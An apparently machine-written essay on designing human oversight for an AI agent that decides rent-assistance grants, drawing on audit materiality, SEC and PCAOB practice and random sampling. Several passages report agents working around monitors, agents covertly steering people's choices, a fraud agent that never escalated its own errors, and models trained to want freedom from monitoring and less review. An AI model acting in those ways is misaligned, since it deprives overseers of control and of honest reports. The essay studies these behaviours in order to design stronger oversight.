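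A sudden increase in flags could cause much longer delays. The report gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take about two years to clear at 50 a week. The report acknowledges that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency. They could also group the flags, since flags from one incident may need only a few decisions.

The rent fund could easily face a smaller version of this problem. If a software update left the agent unable to read one bank's statements, the agent might refer 500 applications in a week, which would take the caseworkers ten weeks to read. When the queue exceeds one week's work, the software should alert the fund's manager and sort the waiting cases by cause. She can then have the update reversed instead of asking her staff to read 500 bank statements.

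### A published scheme with three levels of approval

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a system for agents that help banks and other financial firms investigate possible attacks. It sorts what an agent wants to do into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
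| 1 | Looking up a suspicious address, summarising an alert | Nothing |
| 2 | Reversible steps to contain an attack, drafting a notice to a regulator | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse, binding on the firm with regulators, or that affect customers | Explicit approval from a named person, with recorded reasons |

In their example, an email that seems to come from a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent classifies the email as probably fake, with a confidence of 0.71, and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. The firm can reverse both steps, so the case falls into tier 2, and the agent stops until an analyst signs.

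Tier 3 sensibly requires a named approver, because if "the security team" must approve something, each member can assume that a colleague has checked it. The recorded reasons also let a later reviewer see whether the approver thought about the case. But the coordinating agent chooses the tier, so it can send a matter to the wrong person if it misjudges the severity. Fatouros and colleagues plan to test whether it chooses correctly but have not yet done so.

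The tiers also include no time limit for the approver and no replacement if she never answers. They would be hard to apply to the rent fund, because nearly everything it does affects its customers. If refusals belonged in tier 3, a named person would have to approve all 10,000 a year. If the designer put routine refusals in tier 1 to avoid that, the agent could refuse the woman on her cousin's sofa without asking anyone. The tiers rank actions by how much harm they could do, which doesn't determine who should decide.

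Developers haven't settled that question for their own work either. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval of certain decisions as its agents take over more research, but has not said which ones.

### Recipients and deadlines at the rent fund

The fund can send errors of fact to caseworkers, possible breaches of the law to the city's lawyer, and questions of policy to the residents' committee:

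| Matter | Recipient | Deadline | If the recipient doesn't act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible error affecting a household that faces eviction | Caseworker | One working day | Fund manager |
| Violence or threats at home | Caseworker | Two working days | Fund manager |
| Landlord's new bank details | Caseworker | Before the next payment | Fund manager |
| Conflicting documents near the income limit | Caseworker | One week | Fund manager |
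| Sign that the fund may be breaking the law | City lawyer | Notice in one working day, answer in five | The city's chief lawyer, then the committee's chair |
| New reason for refusal, or new reading of a rule | Residents' committee | Next meeting | City council, after two meetings |

Caseworkers should be able to meet the first deadline, strict as it looks, because 29 eviction cases a week is only about six a day. If they can't, the manager will find out the next morning.

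Errors that affect many grants need a separate reporting route. The manager should see each one above $20,000, the limit for trivial errors, and the committee should hear at once if the total passes $400,000. Following AS 1301, the committee should also get a short monthly list of the errors the manager has left uncorrected, with her reasons, and of the corrected errors that were found only because of an outside complaint.

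The threshold for telling the city lawyer should follow Section 10A and ignore the amount of money involved. Suppose the three housing lawyers write in about clients whose disability payments the agent had counted as wages. The three grants total about $3,000, far below the cutoff for trivial amounts, but the law may forbid the city to count those payments at all. The city lawyer should hear about the problem within a day, and she can tell the fund to hold similar refusals while she checks.

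The notice should go directly to the lawyer instead of through the manager. The manager may have told the agent to count disability payments, perhaps to save money, and would then be the wrong person to decide whether the complaint deserves a lawyer's time. Part 205 accounts for this problem by letting a lawyer bypass executives who would ignore her.

### What the agent does while it waits

Some agents lose a lot of time waiting for people. Pistillo and colleagues say Anthropic has reported that about 80% of the time in its Claude sessions is spent this way, and they expect such delays to push companies to remove people from the process. The rent fund's agent can start on the next application while it waits. The delay hurts the applicant instead, so the right thing to do depends on how much it would harm her.

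In most cases the agent should hold only the step in doubt and carry on with the rest. If the committee hasn't decided whether travel repayments count as income, the cleaner can have $940 now and the other $60 later. Holding all 830 or so such grants each month would do far more harm than wrongly paying the disputed $60. A household facing eviction should get the full $1,000, since the fund risks only $60.

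The decision to refuse the woman on the sofa can't be divided like this. Normally the agent should keep her application open and tell her that the committee has to decide it and when it meets. But suppose she has found a room and needs the deposit by Friday, and the next meeting is three weeks away. If there is an even chance that the committee will rule in her favour, paying her now has an expected cost of $500 to the fund. If the agent waits, there is an even chance that she will wrongly lose the room. If losing it would do more than $1,000 of harm, it's better to pay.

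The agent shouldn't make that decision, since it would be guessing the answer to the question it had just referred. The committee's chair can make it within one working day, much as an auditor can take an urgent matter to the audit committee's chair first. Her decision should apply only to this household, and the full committee should still settle the question at its next meeting. The committee could let her approve up to 20 such grants between meetings. Twenty grants would cost about $20,000, an amount the fund already regards as trivial.

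Silence should not count as approval. If the deadline passes, the case goes to the next person in the table, and the agent still may not send the refusal. The hold should also cover other actions that would have the same result. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors generally block single actions and that agents do look for workarounds. For example, if the software blocks the refusal but lets the agent close the file as abandoned, the woman still gets nothing.

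### Why a free caseworker shouldn't settle policy

Sending the question about the sofa to whichever caseworker has time would make the answer depend on who was free, although it would be quicker because she knows the rules well and could answer within the hour. Suppose three of the fund's five caseworkers would accept a person without a tenancy and two would refuse. If two women with identical applications each get a caseworker at random, there is a 48% chance that one gets a grant and the other doesn't.

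The fund could avoid this by making the agent follow the first answer in every later case. That would be worse in one respect, because a single caseworker would be setting policy for the whole city, and the committee might never hear about it. She could do this without realising it, since to her it would look like one more application to approve or refuse.

An auditor reports an error to a manager first, and takes it higher only if it is serious or the manager neglects it, because the manager has the authority to correct it. That order doesn't work for questions about whom the fund is for, because a caseworker has no authority to decide them, however small the sum or prompt her response. Those questions should go straight to the committee. If one reaches a caseworker by mistake, she needs a way to mark it "not mine to decide" instead of having to approve or refuse it.

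A caseworker can still help by preparing the case. In a recent trial described by Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people picked that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests, but the result is still a good reason not to let the agent write the committee's only briefing. The caseworker could check the facts and set out the best argument for each ruling, including how many other applicants it would affect. She can do that in the few hours a week that the other referrals leave free, and the committee can then make up its own mind.

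## Checking the decisions that were never referred upward

The rent fund's recipients and deadlines only help with matters that somebody refers. If the agent decides that a question is too small for the residents' committee, the committee never hears about it and can't object. Companies have long had the same power over their investors, and the person deciding often benefits from not disclosing a problem. A finance director who calls an error immaterial avoids an embarrassing announcement and may keep her bonus. Her auditor can disagree, but investors usually don't learn about the error or the disagreement.

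### What companies wrote when the SEC asked

Some of these arguments become public. When a company mentions in a filing that it has corrected an immaterial error, SEC staff sometimes write to ask how it decided the error was immaterial. The company has ten days to reply, and the letters become public after the review ends. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) studies the replies to 108 such letters about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015.

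In 76 of these cases, the company compared the error, which it had judged immaterial, with its earnings. In the worst-affected period, the median error was 23.7% of earnings, and three-quarters of the errors exceeded 7.9%.

Low earnings explain part of this. Suppose the manufacturer, which normally earns $80 million a year, earns $1 million in one quarter. An error of $237,000 is 23.7% of that quarter's earnings but about 0.3% of a normal year's. Acito and colleagues found that low or near-zero earnings accounted for about half of the quarters and years in which an error exceeded 5%.

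The other half are harder to explain. Auditors may be more lenient about years that are already over. In a larger database, errors exceeded 5% of earnings in 25.9% of the past years that companies corrected, compared with 12.6% of the current years that absorbed a correction. A partner at a Big Four audit firm confirmed this leniency to the researchers and said the SEC wanted fewer formal restatements.

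Some companies also exaggerated how unusual their bad periods were. Companies claimed that earnings or cash flow had been abnormally low in 69 quarters and years. In 12 of these, or 17%, the figure was at least as high as the company's average for the previous three years, even after the researchers set aside companies that were close to breaking even. When the researchers compared each period with the ones just before and after it, the share of doubtful claims rose to 26%. They found no case in which the SEC questioned such a claim, although its staff could have checked it against the company's published accounts.

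In 56 of the replies, companies considered all nine of SAB 99's qualitative factors. In 41 they considered some, and in 11 they considered none. They most often left out whether they could have measured the item precisely, a factor that tends to count against them. In about 41% of the replies, companies admitted that at least one factor pointed towards materiality but still called the error immaterial. That isn't necessarily wrong, since the factors have no weights, and most of the admissions concerned precise measurement. But eight companies admitted that the error had increased managers' pay.

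The SEC challenged 17 of the 108 explanations. In ten cases it only wanted a fuller analysis. It openly disagreed with the other seven, but eventually accepted the company's view in four of them. It asked two companies to announce that investors should no longer rely on their old accounts. One did so, but the other refused, and the SEC took no further action.

This restraint could mean that the SEC was lax, that it found the explanations convincing, or that it wanted to reserve formal restatements for serious errors. The researchers found no sign that companies hid their worst periods from the SEC. But the SEC was more likely to challenge a company that admitted that one of the SAB 99 factors applied, which gives other companies a reason not to admit it.

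In difficult cases, companies and auditors in the sample often judged errors far above 5% immaterial, and the SEC usually let those decisions stand after reading their reasons. But the sample can't show how large a typical immaterial error is, because the SEC asked about only 4.2% of the 2,748 corrections in the database and tended to choose larger and more complicated errors. The sample also leaves out every error that a company never disclosed, and those are the hardest to check.

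Some companies may also have improved their reasons after the SEC wrote to them. Auditors limit this by demanding a written analysis when the company first makes the judgment. The rent fund's agent should likewise record why it didn't refer a decision before the decision takes effect, in a log it can't edit. If it wrote the explanation only after a complaint, nobody could tell whether it had considered the question when it made the decision.

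### Corrections that few people notice

By 2020, about three-quarters of restatements were "little r" restatements, also called revisions, in which the company judges the error immaterial to each past year. Because of that judgment, the company doesn't have to announce the restatement and explains the change only in a footnote.

Revisions are easy to miss. Acito and colleagues found that 83% of the companies in their sample put no label on the face of the corrected statements, and only 7% used the word "restated". A shareholder who skips the footnotes may not notice that last year's profit has changed.

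It's unclear whether the large share of revisions is a problem. If every correction required an alarming announcement, managers would argue harder that no correction was necessary. Executives also have less reason than before to choose a revision to protect their bonuses. After either kind of restatement, a rule the SEC adopted in 2022 requires listed companies to recover pay that executives wouldn't have earned on the corrected figures.

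The rent fund should also make small corrections easy, so that a caseworker can fix a misread wage in a minute. But the log should keep the wrong figure next to the right one. Otherwise each correction would hide one of the agent's errors and make its record look better.

### Publishing the threshold

British auditors already publish their thresholds, so investors can spot extremely loose ones, like those that went with more restatements in the US.

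The evidence on whether publishing the threshold helps is mixed. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019) found that after Britain introduced longer audit reports, companies became less likely to narrowly meet analysts' forecasts, and audit fees did not rise detectably. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) found no significant change in audit quality, fees or investors' reactions. The longer reports also describe the main risks in the accounts, and both teams studied the reports as a whole, so neither result isolates the effect of publishing the threshold.

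One objection to publishing a threshold is that managers learn how large an error they can get away with. The risk is real, since some companies did keep deliberate errors below 5%, but they didn't need an audit report to guess the threshold because everyone knew the rule of thumb. British auditors also publish their figure only after the audit is finished. And even a manager who knows that the threshold is $4 million isn't told which invoices the auditor will check.

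The rent fund should publish its $400,000 level, its $100 level for households facing eviction, and the committee's list of reasons for refusal. A tenant who knows about the $100 level can complain if no caseworker looked at her case. But the fund should keep the details of its fraud checks private, since a thief who knew that the agent referred payments above $5,000 would ask for $4,900. Nobody, including the agent, should know in advance which unreferred decisions a caseworker will check.

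### A dispute over inspection results

The PCAOB checks auditors by reviewing some of their work. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Part I.A of each inspection report lists the audits in which the firm had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts in those audits may still be correct.

Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports that inspectors found such deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms (the Big Four) in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the number of audits with these deficiencies fell from 18 of 64 to three of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

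George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. He notes that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps the process confidential.

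His calculation rules out luck only if the inspectors chose audits the same way both years. The PCAOB tends to pick risky audits, so a change in how it picks them could lower the rate even if auditors and inspectors worked as before.

Some evidence suggests that at least part of the improvement was real. While the 2025 inspections were still under way, the PCAOB's acting chair said he was certain deficiency rates would fall again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The new chair took office only in February 2026, so his arrival can't explain the whole improvement, though it might help explain its size. Kramer also complained that the PCAOB had not explained the results. Two months later, its staff published a report that found better audits at a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates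 Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026).

Canada's audit regulator reported significant findings in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025 (CPAB, 2026). Canadian audits seem to have improved too, but without a second large improvement in 2025. The Canadian figures include many smaller firms, so the comparison is rough and inconclusive.

US inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected. These findings are evidence against a general laxness among inspectors, but not against Kramer's suspicion that the biggest firms got special treatment. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026)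 counted 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58, but enforcement is a separate process from inspection.

The 8% probably reflects both better audits and something else, and outsiders can't tell how much is due to each. The rent fund could easily have the same problem. If caseworkers overturned 20% of referred decisions last year and 8% this year, the agent may have improved, but the caseworkers may also have become tired, or the agent may be sending them easier cases. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the caseworkers as well.

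### Planting errors to test reviewers

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors a reviewer missed. Errors may also be too rare to measure how reliably the reviewer catches them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a reviewer who missed one would appear to catch only half. A tester who plants errors knows where they all are and can use as many as she needs.

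For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper.

An unreferred policy question is also a kind of omission. The file looks complete and contains nothing obviously wrong, so a reviewer has to notice that the agent should have asked something. This makes Litvak's result discouraging, although seven errors are too few to prove much. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, so a tool that objected to every sentence would have scored 100.

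We know less about the people who supervise AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the human reviewers who read what AI companies' monitoring software flags. They suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, throughout the agents' work and counting those that neither the software nor a person finds. Testing only flagged work would leave out the flaws the software missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests checking random subsets of AI systems' work as well, and recording how serious each defect was and how long it took someone to find it.

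Planted errors have two limitations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that they measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A designer who had never wondered whether bus fares count as income would not plant an error about them. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, so people may do worse in their real jobs than in a test.

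Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of "fictional human oversight", in which a person appears to be in control but lacks the time, evidence or authority to change anything. The rent fund should trace each planted error through to the final outcome. If a caseworker spots that a grant is $200 too low but the software still pays the original amount, the test has found a serious problem even though the caseworker passed.

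### A fraud investigator that never asked for help

The rule that decides what to refer needs testing too. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested an AI agent that investigated possible fraud in simulated mobile-phone payments. An ordinary statistical program first scored each payment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be fraudulent. The agent, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 model, then investigated 60 payments with middling scores, half of them fraudulent. It could look up the payment, the score and the reasons for it, the accounts involved, and similar past cases, and had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

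The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases and never chose "escalate". The statistical program alone, counting any score of 0.5 or more as fraud, was right in 43. They disagreed on eight payments, and the agent was wrong about six of them.

Its explanations gave little warning of this. In one case, an account that had received money from nine different senders was involved in a withdrawal of about 412,000. The program's score was 0.677. The agent called that score its strongest evidence, but decided the payment was legitimate because the nearest past case it found was legitimate. The payment was fraudulent. A manager who read only the written reasons might well have approved the decision.

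After seeing the results, Sharma wrote a rule that would refer a payment to a person if the agent disagreed with the program and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule would have referred two of the 60 cases, and the agent had been wrong about both.

The agent made 21 errors in 60 cases. The rule referred two cases, both of them errors, so its precision (the share of referred cases that were errors) was 100%. The other 19 errors stayed among the 58 cases that nobody would have reviewed, so its recall (the share of all errors that it referred) was under 10%. The accuracy of the decisions left to the agent rose only from 65% to 67%.

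Precision alone flatters a rule because a rule can improve its precision by referring less. An agent that referred one obvious mistake a year would have perfect precision. Here are three possible rules for the same 60 cases:

| Rule | Cases referred | Errors among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer strong disagreements | 2 | 2 | 100% | 10% |
| Refer every disagreement | 8 | 6 | 75% | 29% |
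| Refer everything | 60 | 21 | 35% | 100% |

The middle rule seems better than Sharma's if a person has time to review eight cases. But even that rule would miss 15 of the 21 errors, because it relies on the agent and the program disagreeing, and in those cases they made the same mistake.

Sharma calls the rule exploratory, and there are good reasons not to rely on its precision. He fitted it to the same cases he used to test it. Two successes out of two are also weak evidence, since a rule with a true precision of only 22% would do as well about one time in 20. Half of the payments in the test were fraudulent, compared with about one in 560 in a similar set of hard cases. In all eight disagreements, the program suspected fraud and the agent didn't. If nearly all payments are legitimate, the agent will usually be right in such disagreements, and most referrals will be false alarms.

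The test was small and the model is now old, so a current agent might do much better. But the scoring method applies to any agent, and calculating recall requires knowing how many errors are in the cases the agent did not refer.

### When an agent recommends less review

An agent's training may also affect how it responds to being checked. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained versions of several models on different sets of principles. One set described a virtuous agent with its own projects and a sense of dignity, and another described an agent that defers to people. The more training models received on the first set, the more they showed attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI. The researchers tested for, among other things, a wish to be free of constant monitoring.

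The researchers created these models for the experiment, so the results don't show that commercial agents behave this way. The models trained for deference showed the least of this behaviour, but people could more easily get them to help with harmful requests.

The rent fund's agent might argue for less review even if it has no wish for freedom. If the city scores it on how quickly it closes applications, it may report that caseworkers overturn few of its decisions and recommend that they review fewer. This could be good advice, but the agent's own choices helped determine which decisions the caseworkers saw, so a low rate of overturned cases is weak evidence about the decisions they didn't see. The committee should set the number of reviews and change it only on evidence that the agent didn't select.

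### Ten random cases a week

The fund can get such evidence by reserving 10 of its 50 weekly reviews for decisions the agent did not refer, which a separate program selects at random. The other 40 go to referred cases.

Those ten reviews leave less room for referrals. The eviction cases, conflicting documents and fixed triggers come to about 46 referrals a week, so at least six will no longer fit. The agent can rank the ten or so cases with conflicting documents by expected loss and refer only the top four. The others join the pool of unreferred decisions, where the random sample may pick them.

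Caseworkers check some decisions at random instead of reading six more doubtful ones because the agent decides which decisions are doubtful. If it is confident and wrong, only a check that ignores its confidence will find the mistake.

Over a year, the caseworkers review the 2,080 cases the agent refers and a random sample of 520 from the 47,920 decisions it doesn't. Suppose the sample contains no errors. The other unreferred decisions may still contain some, but the auditor's rule of 3/p picks, used in reverse, gives an upper limit on the error rate. If about 3/520, or 0.58%, of the unreferred decisions were wrong, a sample of 520 would have only a 5% chance of missing them all. The fund can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.58% of the unreferred decisions, or about 276, are wrong.

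If the caseworkers find one error instead of none, the upper bound rises from 276 decisions to about 440, or about 0.9% of the total. The committee can decide whether that is acceptable, and it may well decide that even 276 is too many.

The calculation assumes that a caseworker recognises every error she sees. If planted errors show that she catches 80%, the upper bound when she finds no errors rises from 276 to about 346. One invented application a week would be enough to estimate the catch rate roughly, and would add only 2% to the caseworkers' reading. They should know that the tests exist, but not which files are tests.

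A caseworker should also decide each sampled case herself, using the payslips and the lease, before she sees the agent's answer or reasons, because Sharma's agent gave coherent reasons for its wrong decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people can't reliably catch an AI system's errors by reviewing its outputs alone.

Even a careful sample will miss several kinds of problem:

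- **Rare harms.** If the agent makes the same serious mistake in 50 of the 47,920 cases, there is a 58% chance that the year's sample contains none of them. If five letters go to homes where a violent partner lives, the chance of missing them all is about 95%. The fund needs its fixed trigger for those letters because sampling won't protect the people who receive them.
- **New mistakes.** A software update in December could introduce an error that the previous eleven months' samples say nothing about. Four weeks after the update, the fund would have only 40 relevant reviews. Even if they were all clean, the true error rate could be about 7%. The caseworkers should therefore check more cases after any change to the agent.
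- **Mistakes in a small group.** Only about a fifth of the decisions are refusals, so the sample might include about 100. If none were wrong, the error rate for refusals could still be as high as 3%. The fund could sample five refusals and five grants each week, and weight the results when it estimates the overall rate.
- **Applications without a decision.** If the program samples only grants and refusals, it will never pick a file that the agent closed as abandoned. The pool should include every way an application can end.

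The sample can also miss a misreading that the caseworkers share. About 10,000 grants a year include travel repayments, so roughly 100 of them would be in the sample of 520. If the caseworkers also think that bus fares count as income, they will mark all 100 as correct, and the fund will report an error rate of zero.

A different reader might help with this, though more sampling wouldn't. Each month, a member of the residents' committee could read five of the sampled files with the names removed and look for choices that the committee never made.
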